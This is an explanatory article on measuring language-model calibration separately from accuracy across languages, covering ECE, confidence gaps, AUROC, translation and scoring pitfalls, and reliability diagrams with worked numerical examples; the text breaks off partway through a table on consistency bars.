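# Measuring Calibration Separately from Accuracy Across Languages

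## Accuracy, confidence and calibration

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence in its answers matches how often those answers are right. For example, when a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains on about 70% of those days. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can similarly attach a probability to its answers in any language it handles.

A model usually gets different scores on the same exam in two languages. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Meta's LLaMA3 on multiple-choice questions translated by people. The model answered 61.2% correctly in English and 32.2% in Swahili. Its accuracy was much lower in Swahili, but these scores alone don't show whether its confidence also fell. If its confidence averaged about 61% in English and about 32% in Swahili, it fell along with accuracy, which would at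 least warn Swahili speakers that the answers were less reliable. They would get no such warning if confidence averaged 61% in both languages.

Anyone who accepts a model's answers only above a certain confidence needs that cut-off to give the same accuracy in each language. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models that return a probability for every option. The cut-off that gave 95% accuracy in English gave only 90% in Tamil, which doubles the share of wrong answers among the accepted ones.

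### The basic terms

Accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly. Confidence is a number from 0 to 1, taken as the model's probability that its answer is correct. For multiple-choice questions, researchers commonly use the probability the model assigns to the option it picks, though some ask the model to write a number instead.

A model is calibrated when the two agree at every level of confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard example: out of 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8 each, 80 should be correct. As a formula, perfect calibration requires that

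P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

Calibration describes groups of answers. A confidence of 0.7 on a single answer can't be right or wrong, since the answer is either correct or it isn't. Torabian and Urner (2024), in *Calibration through the Lens of Interpretability*, criticize the whole notion of calibration because a confidence of 0.7 describes all the inputs that receive it, and a user looking at one answer typically doesn't know what the other inputs are.

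Pooling answers from different languages can hide miscalibration in each language. Suppose a model gives 100 English answers and 100 Swahili answers, each with 0.7 confidence, and gets 80 of the English ones and 60 of the Swahili ones right. It looks perfectly calibrated overall because 140 of the 200 answers, or 70%, are right. But its confidence is 10 percentage points too low in English and 10 too high in Swahili. A claim about calibration in one language therefore needs a measurement on that language's answers alone.

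The simplest measure of overconfidence or underconfidence is the confidence gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy. It is positive for an overconfident model and negative for an underconfident one. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026) gave several models 172 questions from Spain's specialist-training exams in Spanish and in English. Microsoft-Decision-1 was overconfident, with a mean confidence of 95.0% and an accuracy of 87.8% in Spanish, and 93.4% and 86.0% in English, a gap of about +7 points in each language. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna was underconfident. It answered 97.7% of the questions correctly in both languages, but its mean confidence was 92.8% in Spanish and 91.4% in English, so its gaps were about −5 and −6 points.

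### Expected calibration error

Because the confidence gap is an average, errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a model gives half its answers with 95% confidence and gets 85% of them right, and gives the other half with 45% confidence and gets 55% right. Its mean confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so the gap is zero, even though the model is overconfident by 10 points on the first half and underconfident by 10 points on the second.

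Expected calibration error, or ECE, avoids this by measuring the mismatch at each level of confidence before averaging. Sort the answers into groups ("bins") with similar confidence. In each bin, work out the accuracy and the mean confidence, and take the difference between them without its sign. Then average those differences, so that a bin with more answers counts for more:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |acc_b − conf_b|

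Here n is the total number of answers, n_b is the number in bin b, and acc_b and conf_b are the accuracy and mean confidence in that bin. For the model in the last paragraph, accuracy and mean confidence differ by 10 points in each bin, so the ECE is 10 points.

The bins are there for a practical reason. Confidence can take any value between 0 and 1, so in a real test very few answers share exactly the same one, and there would be nothing to compute an accuracy from. Guo and colleagues cut the range into intervals of equal width. Du and colleagues use 15 of them, Zhou and colleagues use 10. Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues (2024), in *How Flawed Is ECE?*, describe ECE as by far the most common measure of calibration in the machine-learning literature, and also list its known faults, among them that the result can depend on the width of the bins. (The Brier score, the mean squared difference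 between confidence and outcome, is a common companion measure, but it mixes accuracy and calibration in one number.)

ECE has no sign, so a model with an ECE of 10 points could be overconfident, underconfident, or overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others. It therefore helps to report the confidence gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy, alongside ECE. *On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and its Impact on Refinement* (Singh, Bay and colleagues, 2021) shows that the two are equal if a model is overconfident in every bin, because the absolute values then drop out of the ECE formula.

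### A worked example

In this invented example, a model answers a 1,000-question test once in language A and once in language B. Its confidence takes only three values, each with its own bin, to keep the arithmetic short.

| Confidence | A: answers | A: correct | A: accuracy | B: answers | B: correct | B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 546 | 91% | 200 | 182 | 91% |
| 0.75 | 200 | 142 | 71% | 300 | 213 | 71% |
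| 0.45 | 200 | 82 | 41% | 500 | 205 | 41% |
| All | 1,000 | 770 | 77% | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |

In A the model gets 546 + 142 + 82 = 770 questions right, or 77%. In B it gets 182 + 213 + 205 = 600 right, or 60%, so its accuracy is 17 points lower in B.

Mean confidence weights each value by the number of answers that have it:

- In A: (600 × 0.95 + 200 × 0.75 + 200 × 0.45) / 1,000 = (570 + 150 + 90) / 1,000 = 0.81.
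- In B: (200 × 0.95 + 300 × 0.75 + 500 × 0.45) / 1,000 = (190 + 225 + 225) / 1,000 = 0.64.

So mean confidence also falls by 17 points, from 81% to 64%, and the confidence gap is +4 points in both languages.

For ECE, go through the bins. At 0.95 the accuracy is 91%, a difference of 4 points; at 0.75 it is 71%, again 4 points; at 0.45 it is 41%, and again 4. These differences are the same in A and B, and only the weights change:

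- In A: 0.6 × 4 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.2 × 4 = 4 points.
- In B: 0.2 × 4 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 4 points.

The model is slightly and equally overconfident in both languages, though it is far less accurate in one of them. Since the questions are the same, at least 400 of those it answered with 0.95 confidence in language A must have been answered with lower confidence in language B.

### Discrimination

Someone choosing which answers to trust also wants the right answers to have higher confidence than the wrong ones. This property is called discrimination (Singh and colleagues use the older term "refinement"), and it depends only on the order of the confidence values. Halving every confidence a model gives therefore changes its calibration but not its discrimination.

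The usual measure of how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means that every correct answer ranks above every wrong one, and 0.5 is what chance would give.

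Language A has 770 correct and 230 wrong answers, which makes 177,100 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 112,852 pairs and ties in 47,396. Counting each tie as half, AUROC is (112,852 + 23,698) / 177,100, or about 0.77. The same calculation for language B, over 240,000 pairs, gives about 0.72. Discrimination is a little weaker in B even though every bin has the same accuracy as in A, mainly because half of B's answers have a confidence of 0.45, and the right and wrong answers among them tie.

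Calibration and discrimination can differ much more than that. Singh and colleagues describe three hypothetical classifiers, all with an accuracy of about 50%. The first has the lowest ECE, 6 points, but its AUROC of 0.77 makes it the least useful for choosing which answers to keep. The second has an ECE of 18 points and an AUROC of 0.99, so its confidence values are wrong as probabilities but nearly perfect for sorting good answers from bad. They would prefer the third, which has an ECE of 8 points and an AUROC of 0.89.

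### Neither quantity fixes the other

Machine-learning researchers have long treated accuracy and calibration as separate. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) call calibration "an orthogonal concern to accuracy" in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*.

When a model gives every answer the same confidence q, all its answers fall in one bin. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* that ECE then reduces to |a − q|, where a is the accuracy. A model that is always right but always gives 60% confidence therefore has an ECE of |1 − 0.6|, or 40 points, all of it from underconfidence. A model that is right half the time and always gives 50% has an ECE of |0.5 − 0.5| = 0, apart from sampling error on a finite test. This second model is perfectly calibrated but nearly useless, because giving every answer the same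 confidence makes its AUROC 0.5 and leaves a user unable to tell which answers to believe.

Torabian and Urner prove the general claim with a pair of models that are even closer together. Suppose two kinds of question are equally common, and the right answer is always "no" to the first kind and always "yes" to the second. A model that always gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 is calibrated but no better than guessing. Changing that probability by just 0.01, to 0.49 on the first kind and 0.51 on the second, makes the model pick the right answer every time. But its confidence in those answers is only 0.51, so its ECE rises from 0 to 49 points.

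These examples are constructed, and real models don't behave so neatly, but one real model can also be more accurate than another and worse calibrated. Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, an old 5-layer image classifier, with a 110-layer ResNet on the same pictures. The ResNet was more accurate but worse calibrated. Its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while LeNet's confidence and accuracy roughly matched. They also found that increasing weight decay, a training setting that keeps a network's weights small, continued to improve calibration well past the point where accuracy was highest.

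Between languages, too, lower accuracy doesn't always mean worse calibration. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, LLaMA3's ECE was 4.6 points in English and 23.8 in Swahili, but only 8.2 in Yoruba, where it was less accurate than in Swahili. It answered 27.4% of the Yoruba questions correctly, when guessing would get about 25%, and its confidence was fairly close to that low accuracy.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of questions in Māori. A small model with no Māori can answer "I don't know" every time, whereas a model with a little Māori has to estimate its confidence on each question. On this view, calibration is hard when a model has only partial knowledge of a language, as most current models do for most of the languages they handle.

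ECE still depends on accuracy, because accuracy is a term in the formula |a − q|. If a model reports 90% confidence on every answer in two languages, and gets 77% right in one and 60% in the other, its ECE is 13 points in the first and 30 in the second, though its confidence is the same. Accuracy alone doesn't determine calibration error, but if a model is overconfident throughout, a fall in accuracy will raise the error unless confidence falls as well. In an underconfident model, a fall in accuracy can lower the error. If a model that always reports 60% confidence drops from 100% right to 80%, its ECE falls from 40 points to 20.

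## Getting comparable answers and confidence in each language

To measure calibration in a language, a researcher needs questions, the model's answers, a label marking each answer right or wrong, and a confidence score for each answer. Any of these four can differ between languages for reasons unrelated to the model's knowledge, and that difference can change the measured accuracy or ECE.

### Questions

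Comparing languages requires questions of equal difficulty, so researchers usually translate one set into every language, which gives a parallel test set. Zhou and colleagues use four such sets, all translated by humans. MMMLU translates MMLU, an English collection of four-option exam questions, and covers 15 languages including English. Belebele has multiple-choice reading-comprehension questions in 122 language variants. MGSM has 250 English grade-school maths problems and their translations into ten languages. MKQA has open questions, for which the model writes short answers. A researcher who samples from such a set should use the same question numbers in every language, since separate random samples would differ in difficulty.

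The alternative is to collect questions in each language from scratch. *On the Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs* (Yang, Roth and colleagues, 2023) uses both kinds of test. XQuAD has the same 1,190 questions in 12 languages. TyDiQA avoids translation errors because its questions were collected separately in each language, but its Korean and Telugu questions differ, so one set may be harder than the other.

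Translation errors can be serious. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives examples from translated copies of MMLU. In French, a 14-year-old boy with breast growth becomes a female patient, which changes the diagnosis. In Slovene, two different answer options have the same wording. In Danish, a 200-acre plot in a law question becomes 200 hectares, about two and a half times the area.

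Zhou and colleagues prefer human translations because machine translation can introduce bias, but human translations can also contain errors. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, found subtle errors in the professionally translated MGSM. In one problem, the German version gives a discount on every additional glass instead of every second glass. In another, it asks how many girls are in the girl scouts instead of how many are not. Despite another error, which changed "Tuesday" to "Thursday", most models inferred the intended meaning and solved the problem. Peter and colleagues also reworded 22 of the 250 English originals, mostly because they were ambiguous. One asked for a duration without specifying minutes.

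### Answers

A program has to extract the answer from a model's text reply. One widely used script for MGSM looks for a fixed phrase, such as "Answer" in the language of the question, and takes the last number after it. The script treats a full stop as a decimal point, as English does, so it reads 2.000 as 2, though a model writing in French may mean two thousand. In Bengali, models often replied in Bengali numerals, which didn't match an answer key in Western digits.

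Peter and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French with the original questions and script. Accepting French number formats raised the French score by 10 points, and correcting the questions raised it by another 8.4, to 98.4%. The English score rose to 99.6%, so the gap shrank from 17.6 points to 1.2, or three questions out of 250. Google's Gemma 3 27B went from 45.2% to 91.2% in Bengali, mainly because of the numerals.

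They didn't measure confidence, but suppose GPT-5's confidence had averaged 95% on the French problems. The model would look overconfident by 15 points on the original scoring and underconfident by about 3 on the corrected scoring.

The corrected figures may be somewhat too favourable. Peter and colleagues looked for bad translations among the questions that most strong models failed, and retranslated or reworded them until the models could solve them. This fixed real faults but may have made some questions easier. Even on the corrected test, some smaller models still showed a gap between languages. OpenAI's GPT OSS 20B got 99.6% in English and 81.2% in Swahili.

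### Scores far below chance

Guessing on MMMLU gives 25% accuracy, but Zhou and colleagues list Mistral 7B at 0.1% in Bengali and Qwen2.5 7B at 2.0% in Yoruba. They sampled 1,000 questions per language, so Mistral got one Bengali question right. Guessing would get about 250 right, and nearly always between 210 and 290.

A model guessing at random would still pick the right letter about a quarter of the time, so ignorance can't explain a score near zero. To miss nearly every question, the model would have to identify the right answers and avoid them. It is much more likely that its output wasn't one of the four letters, or that the scoring program failed to match the output to the key.

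One formula in the paper suggests how this could happen, because it takes the model's answer to be the most probable token (a word or piece of a word) in the whole vocabulary. If Mistral's most probable first token is a Bengali character or a line break, the answer counts as wrong even when the right letter is more probable than the other three.

Scores close to 25% can hide the same fault. LLaMA3 got 23.1% on MMMLU in Chinese, which Zhou and colleagues describe as a collapse of capability, but it got 76.5% and 81.2% on Belebele's two Chinese versions. Although Belebele is also easier for LLaMA3 in English, a model that reads Chinese this well should do better than guessing on MMMLU.

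Zhou and colleagues warn against interpreting calibration metrics for languages where accuracy is at or below chance, but they include those languages in their averages. Mistral's accuracy was below 25% in seven of the 14 non-English languages. Its mean non-English ECE is 34.2 points, against 23.9 in English. Leaving out those seven languages lowers the mean to 25.8, which removes most of the gap.

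The Bengali figures for Mistral are also inconsistent. When 999 of 1,000 answers are wrong, an ECE of 49.7 points requires a mean confidence of about 50%. The Brier score would then be at least about 0.5², or 0.25, but the paper reports 0.117.

Anyone who gets such a score should start by reading some of the raw replies. After that, there are a few things to check:

- How many replies contain a valid option? Replies without one need their own count, since scoring them as wrong pairs a confidence with an answer the model never gave.
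- Does the score recover when the program picks the most probable of the four letters and ignores all other tokens?
- Does the model choose the same letter almost every time?
- Are the translated options in the same order as in the answer key?

A second scoring method is also worth trying, because the choice of method can change the score even in English. LLaMA3 scored 61.2% on English MMMLU when Zhou and colleagues compared the probabilities of the answer letters. When it wrote a reply and a program extracted the letter, it scored 40.5% on a subset of 200 questions, a drop too large to be explained by the smaller sample.

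### Correctness labels

Even when the program extracts an answer correctly, it can grade that answer incorrectly. If a translation changes what a question asks and the key stays the same, a model that solves the question as written gets no credit. A mistake in the key has the same effect. Many of these answers have high confidence because the model did solve the question it was given, and ECE can't distinguish them from real overconfidence.

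Take a perfectly calibrated model that answers 1,000 questions, 600 of them with 0.9 confidence and 400 with 0.6. It gets 540 and 240 right. Now suppose that 5% of the questions in each group have a wrong key, which makes 30 questions in the first group and 20 in the second. The model answers 27 and 12 of these correctly and gets marked wrong on all 39. (To keep things simple, none of its wrong answers happens to match a wrong key.)

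| Confidence | Answers | Really correct | Marked correct | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 600 | 540 | 513 | 85.5% |
| 0.6 | 400 | 240 | 228 | 57.0% |
| All | 1,000 | 780 | 741 | 74.1% |

Mean confidence is 78%, so the model now has a confidence gap of +3.9 points. Its ECE is 0.6 × 4.5 + 0.4 × 3 = 3.9 points, although the true value is zero. If the English version of the test has no errors in its answer key, the model will look calibrated in English and overconfident in the other language. Its discrimination also looks worse, with AUROC falling from 0.71 to 0.68, because some confident correct answers now count as confident errors. The same faulty labels would make a model that is underconfident by about 4 points look roughly calibrated.

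Open questions add the problem of matching replies to reference answers. On MKQA, Zhou and colleagues count a reply as correct if it contains a reference answer or a reference answer contains it. That works well enough in English, but many languages change the endings of nouns. In Russian, Moscow is *Moskva* but "in Moscow" is *v Moskve*, so a correct reply of *v Moskve* is marked wrong unless the reference answers include that form. Matching can also be too lenient. If the right answer is 12, a program that compares raw characters will accept 112 because it contains 12.

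### Confidence

A language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, so its confidence in a multiple-choice option can be computed over the whole vocabulary or over the option letters alone. Suppose A gets 0.24, the other three letters get 0.06, 0.06 and 0.04, and all other tokens share the remaining 0.60. Confidence in A is 0.24 over the whole vocabulary and 0.24 / 0.40 = 0.60 when normalised over the options. In a language where the model has seen few exams in this format, more of the probability may go to other tokens, which would lower whole-vocabulary confidence even if the model still preferred A to the other letters just as strongly.

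Zhou and colleagues describe their confidence as normalised over the options, but some of their figures are too low for that. With four options, the highest normalised probability must be at least 25%, but LLaMA3's mean confidence is 23.2% in Chinese and 24.0% in Japanese. Probabilities normalised over the whole vocabulary, which they define elsewhere in the paper, could be that low. If they used those, some of LLaMA3's apparent underconfidence in Japanese, where its accuracy is 43.0%, may come from probability assigned to tokens that aren't options.

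A written answer usually has several tokens. Multiplying their probabilities gives the probability of that exact answer, but the product shrinks as answers get longer. Researchers therefore often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

Here N is the number of tokens in the answer, which depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. A tokenizer built mainly for English may keep a name whole in English and cut it into four pieces in Bengali script. Suppose the model gives the first piece of the right name a probability of 0.5 in both languages and each later piece 0.99, because little else could follow. Confidence is then 0.5 in English and (0.5 × 0.99³)^(1/4), or about 0.83, in Bengali. That is a difference of 33 points, even though the model is no more likely to pick the right name in Bengali.

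In their 2023 study of question answering, Yang and colleagues instead multiply the token probabilities of each candidate answer, then divide by the sum of these products over all candidates. This makes length matter less when the candidates are about equally long. However, two spellings of the same name count as separate candidates and split the probability, which may happen more often in languages that write foreign names in several ways.

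A researcher can estimate a model's confidence without token probabilities by asking the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and measuring the share of replies that agree. The program that measures agreement has to match equivalent replies even when they are written differently. If nine of ten replies give the same number, five in Western digits and four in Bengali numerals, a program that compares characters will find 50% agreement instead of 90%.

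In a method called P(True), the researcher shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is correct, and records the probability the model assigns to "True". Zhou and colleagues asked this follow-up question in English, whatever the language of the original question. On MGSM, ECE stayed between 9.5 and 17.1 points in all eight languages tested, and they suggest that the English wording masked any signal from the original language.

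That explanation is hard to reconcile with their accuracy figures. ECE is always at least as large as the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. In English, LLaMA3 had 65.6% accuracy and an ECE of 11.0 points, so its mean confidence was at least 54.6%. In Bengali, it had 14.0% accuracy and an ECE of 12.2 points, so its mean confidence was at most 26.2%. Confidence therefore fell by at least 28 points, despite the English wording. Translating the second question would avoid mixing languages, but the word for "true" may then be several tokens long or less natural as a reply.

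Finally, researchers can prompt the model for a confidence rating, such as a percentage or a number from 1 to 9. This works even when the model's token probabilities aren't available. But a model may produce round or high numbers more often in one language than in another, or follow the prompt less reliably in languages it handles poorly. Differences in wording between the translated prompts could also shift the ratings.

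*Estimating Uncertainty from Reasoning* (2026), a large multilingual comparison, reports that methods based on token probabilities measure confidence better in smaller models, while asking the model to state its confidence works better in larger ones. A comparison between languages should at least use the same method throughout, and ideally repeat the measurement with a second one.

### MlingConf and the language of the prompt

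*MlingConf* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared mean token probability, P(True) and stated confidence in English, Chinese, Japanese, French and Thai. It distinguishes language-agnostic questions, such as maths problems and general science, from language-specific ones about the culture, society or geography of places where people speak a particular language. The distinction matters because a parallel test set contains the same questions in every language, but a model may be more familiar with their content in some languages than in others. For example, it may have read about a Thai custom mostly in Thai.

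The language-agnostic part uses four English datasets translated by GPT-4. The five versions of each question were compared in pairs, and the question was dropped if more than two of the ten pairs differed in meaning. This removed only one of 1,319 maths problems but cut the trivia questions from 2,000 to 1,238, so the trivia results describe questions that translate well. Linguists checked 50 questions per dataset in each language and judged 94% to 100% of the translations correct. A sample of 50 can't rule out an error rate of 5%, because it would contain no errors about 8% of the time at that rate.

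On these questions, Xue and colleagues conclude that English is the best-calibrated language, while discrimination varies little. GPT-3.5's results fit this conclusion well. Averaged over the datasets and the three sources of confidence, its ECE was 23.0 points in English and between 29.7 and 41.1 in the other languages, while its AUROC stayed between 0.68 and 0.71. Llama-3.1 8B's results fit less well, since its average ECE was 22.8 points in English and 22.6 in French. Which of these two languages looked better calibrated depended on the source of confidence. English was clearly better with mean token probability (15.0 against 23.1), but French was better with P(True) (17.1 against 21.5) and with stated confidence (27.4 against 31.8).

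For the language-specific part, GPT-4 wrote 200 questions for each of the five languages, and 857 of the 1,000 remained after translation and filtering. Xue and colleagues asked Llama-3.1 all of them in every language and measured its confidence by mean token probability. They also tried "native-tone prompting", in which the model first identifies the language a question relates to and then answers in that language.

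| Prompt language | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 77.7% | 0.73 | 12.2 |
| French | 60.9% | 0.72 | 20.5 |
| Chinese | 60.2% | 0.72 | 30.9 |
| Japanese | 44.6% | 0.77 | 32.3 |
| Thai | 35.2% | 0.75 | 40.7 |
| Native-tone | 79.5% | 0.77 | 10.3 |

Accuracy is 42.5 points lower in Thai than in English and ECE is more than three times as high, but AUROC is slightly higher in Thai. Some of the difference in ECE could come from tokenisation, if Llama's tokenizer splits Thai answers into more tokens than English ones.

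Each row covers all 857 questions, of which only 154 are about Thailand, so the Thai row mostly shows how the model handles other countries' culture in Thai. When Xue and colleagues analyzed each country's questions separately, accuracy tended to improve in the matching language, although English did well throughout. This is why native-tone prompting beats using any one language for all the questions. Its advantage over always using English is only 1.8 points of accuracy (about 15 questions) and 1.9 points of ECE.

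## Reading a reliability diagram for each language

A reliability diagram shows at which confidence levels a model is miscalibrated. ECE and the confidence gap can't show this because each reduces a whole test to one number. The diagram plots accuracy against confidence, with one dot for each group of answers. Weather forecasters used these diagrams decades before machine-learning researchers did.

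### Drawing the diagram

Take the invented model that answered the same 1,000 questions in languages A and B.

1. Sort the answers in one language into bins by confidence. In A, 600 answers have a confidence of 0.95, 200 have 0.75 and 200 have 0.45.
2. Plot a dot for each bin, with mean confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A's dots are at (0.95, 0.91), (0.75, 0.71) and (0.45, 0.41).
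3. Draw the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where accuracy equals confidence.
4. Underneath, draw a histogram of the number of answers in each bin.

Each of A's dots is 4 percentage points below the diagonal. B's dots are in the same places, because B has the same accuracy as A at each level of confidence. Only the histograms differ. A's tallest bar is at 0.95, with 600 answers, and B's is at 0.45, with 500.

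When accuracy falls but calibration error stays the same, as here, the dots stay where they are and the histogram shifts to the left. If the model had instead kept A's histogram in language B and still got only 600 questions right, the dots would have to drop. For example, accuracy could be 74%, 54% and 24% in the three bins, which would put every dot 21 points below the diagonal.

The diagram also shows everything needed to compute ECE. The vertical distance from a dot to the diagonal is the mismatch in that bin, and the histogram gives the bin's weight. A dot far from the diagonal has little effect on ECE if its bin holds only five answers. This is easy to miss in papers that draw bars instead of dots. In the diagrams by Zhou and colleagues, a bar's height is the accuracy in that bin, so a tall bar can represent very few answers.

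Some older diagrams place each dot at the centre of its bin instead of at the mean confidence. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) warns that this can move a dot sideways by up to half the bin's width. With bins of width 0.2, the answers at 0.95 fall in a bin centred on 0.9. Their accuracy is 91%, so the dot would appear 1 point above the diagonal, and an overconfident model would look slightly underconfident.

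### Shapes to recognise

If the dots lie below the diagonal, the model is overconfident. When Zhou and colleagues tested Aya, a multilingual model from Cohere, on MMMLU, it had a mean confidence of 76.9% and an accuracy of 48.8%, so its dots must lie well below the diagonal on average. Dots above the diagonal mean underconfidence. LLaMA3 answered 44.4% of the German questions correctly with a mean confidence of 33.8%.

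A curve can also cross the diagonal. The earlier model with a confidence gap of zero is an example, since it got 85% right at 95% confidence and 55% right at 45% confidence. Between those two dots, confidence rises by 50 points and accuracy by only 30, a slope of 0.6. A slope below 1 means the confidence values are too extreme, with the high ones too high and the low ones too low. A slope above 1 means they are too close to the middle.

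A horizontal stretch is the extreme case of a flat slope. Within it, answers given with higher confidence are no more likely to be right. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, found one in rain forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger. When the leading European forecasting system gave a chance of rain anywhere between 40% and 81%, it rained about 48% of the time, so rain was no more likely after a forecast of 80% than after one of 45%.

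Finally, nearly all the answers may cluster at one confidence level. One dot then represents nearly all of them, and it can be on the diagonal, as it would be for the model that always gave 50% and was right half the time. LLaMA3 in Chinese comes close to this, with mean confidence and accuracy both at about 23%. Its mean confidence was 22.2% for correct answers and 23.6% for wrong ones, so confidence barely separated them. In English, it was 68.0% for correct answers and 44.2% for wrong ones.

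Zhou and colleagues report an ECE of 41.9 points for LLaMA3 in Chinese, the worst of its 15 languages. ECE as they define it can't be that high, because it never exceeds the average distance between an answer's confidence and its outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong), which is about 36 points based on the figures above. For Aya, the reported ECE is too low. It averages 24.4 points, but ECE can't be smaller than the gap between confidence and accuracy, which is 28 points.

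Both discrepancies would make sense if their program averaged the bins without weighting them by size. A bin with a few high-confidence answers would then count as much as the bin with almost all the others. The same doubt applies to their other MMMLU ECE figures, including those for Swahili and Yoruba. Their accuracies, mean confidences, AUROCs and Brier scores don't use bins, so this problem can't affect them.

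### Choosing the bins

The running example has only three confidence values, so each gets its own bin. In a real test, someone has to choose the bin boundaries.

Dimitriadis and colleagues took 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey from one statistical method and drew the diagram with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins. The three diagrams look drastically different, including a sharp spike in one bin. Ten bins hold only about nine forecasts each on average, so moving a few rainy days across a bin boundary can shift a dot a long way.

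Wider bins average away more of this noise but can hide real variation. If a model is overconfident at 0.9 and underconfident at 0.7, one bin that covers both may fall on the diagonal. In *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022) argue that binned measures always involve this trade-off, and that the freedom to choose bins lets an analyst fudge the results, deliberately or not. When comparing languages, it is safest to fix the bins before looking at any results and use the same ones for every language.

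An average over many languages may depend less on the number of bins. Zhou and colleagues recomputed LLaMA3's ECE with 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 bins. From 10 bins upwards, the mean over the 14 non-English languages stayed between 22.8 and 23.3 points. The diagram for any one language could still change considerably with the number of bins.

The main alternative to equal-width bins is equal-count bins, which each hold the same number of answers and so give every dot the same amount of data. Equal-width bins can be nearly empty. On a four-option test, for instance, the lowest two of ten equal-width bins are always empty if confidence is normalised over the options, and most of a very confident model's answers may fall in the top one. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated models whose true calibration error they knew and found that equal-count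 bins gave less biased estimates of it.

Equal-count bins have two drawbacks here. The first is that they can split answers with tied confidence across bins. In language B, 500 of the 1,000 answers have a confidence of 0.45, so five of the ten bins of 100 would have identical confidence. Their accuracies would differ only because of the order in which the program listed the tied answers. Dimitriadis and colleagues say ties at the edges of bins are the typical reason equal-count diagrams are also unstable. Ties will be common when a model states its confidence in words, since it tends to reuse a few round numbers.

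Another drawback of equal-count bins is that their edges differ between languages. With three bins, the lowest third of B's answers all have a confidence of 0.45, while the lowest third of A's average about 0.57. A has only 200 answers at 0.45, so its lowest bin also includes some at 0.75. The two lowest dots would be in different places, although the model is equally overconfident in both languages. Equal-width bins make it easier to compare languages at the same confidence.

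### Isotonic regression instead of bins

Dimitriadis and colleagues propose a method called CORP that determines the bins from the data. It uses isotonic regression, which finds the curve that best fits the answers, assuming that accuracy never falls as confidence rises.

The procedure is simple. Start with a separate group for each distinct confidence value, in increasing order. Wherever a group has lower accuracy than the one before it, merge the two, and repeat until accuracy no longer falls anywhere. Suppose a model gives ten answers at each of five confidence levels:

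| Confidence | Correct out of 10 | Accuracy after merging |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 7 | 65% |
| 0.7 | 6 | 65% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 80% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 90% |

Accuracy drops from 70% to 60% between the second and third levels, so those two merge into a group with 13 correct out of 20. The curve is horizontal between 0.6 and 0.7 and rises elsewhere. In the running example, accuracy rises from 41% to 71% to 91%, so no levels merge and the method returns the same three dots for A and B.

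This method doesn't require choosing a number of bins, so two researchers with the same data will draw the same curve. In simulations by Dimitriadis and colleagues, the curve was also closer to the true one than binned diagrams were at every sample size they tried, except when the true curve was nearly horizontal. In that case, a very small number of bins did slightly better. This would apply to a language where the model's confidence is only weakly related to its accuracy.

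The assumption of a rising curve is reasonable for most models, but it can fail in a language that a model handles badly. When Zhou and colleagues tested Microsoft's Phi-4 in Indonesian, its AUROC was 0.43 at an accuracy of 30.7%, so its wrong answers tended to have higher confidence than its correct ones. Isotonic regression would flatten the falling parts of that curve and hide the reversal. An ordinary binned diagram is therefore also worth drawing whenever AUROC is near or below 0.5.

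Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues drop both the bins and the assumption that the curve rises. They sort the answers by confidence and plot a running total of outcome minus confidence, divided by the number of answers. The line slopes down where the model is overconfident and up where it is underconfident, and its steepness gives the size of the error. In the running example, the line falls at a steady average rate to −0.04 in both languages. The final value is always the confidence gap with its sign reversed. The plot takes some getting used to because readers have to look at slopes instead of heights.

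### Consistency bars

Even a perfectly calibrated model's dots won't all fall on the diagonal. Roelofs and colleagues simulated such a model, drew 200 answers from it, and sorted them into 15 equal-width bins. The resulting diagram appears to show a badly calibrated model.

Bröcker and Smith (2007), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, introduced consistency bars to show how far a calibrated model's dots would stray by chance. The method works with any choice of bins:

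1. Draw a new set of answers, as large as the original one, at random from the model's own confidence values. The same value can come up more than once.
2. Mark each answer correct or wrong at random, using its confidence as the probability of being correct. This makes the simulated model calibrated by construction.
3. Compute the accuracy in each bin.
4. Repeat many times. For a 90% bar, keep the range that contains the middle 90% of the simulated accuracies in that bin.

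A quicker method skips the simulation and uses the binomial distribution, treating the number of answers in each bin as fixed. *Classifier Calibration* considers resampling more accurate, because in reality the number of answers in a bin and their mean confidence also vary. For the running example, the quick method gives these 90% bars:

| Confidence | Accuracy in A and B | Bar in A | Bar in B |
|---|---|---|---|
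| 0.95 | 91% | 93.5% to 96.5% | 92.5% to 97.5% |
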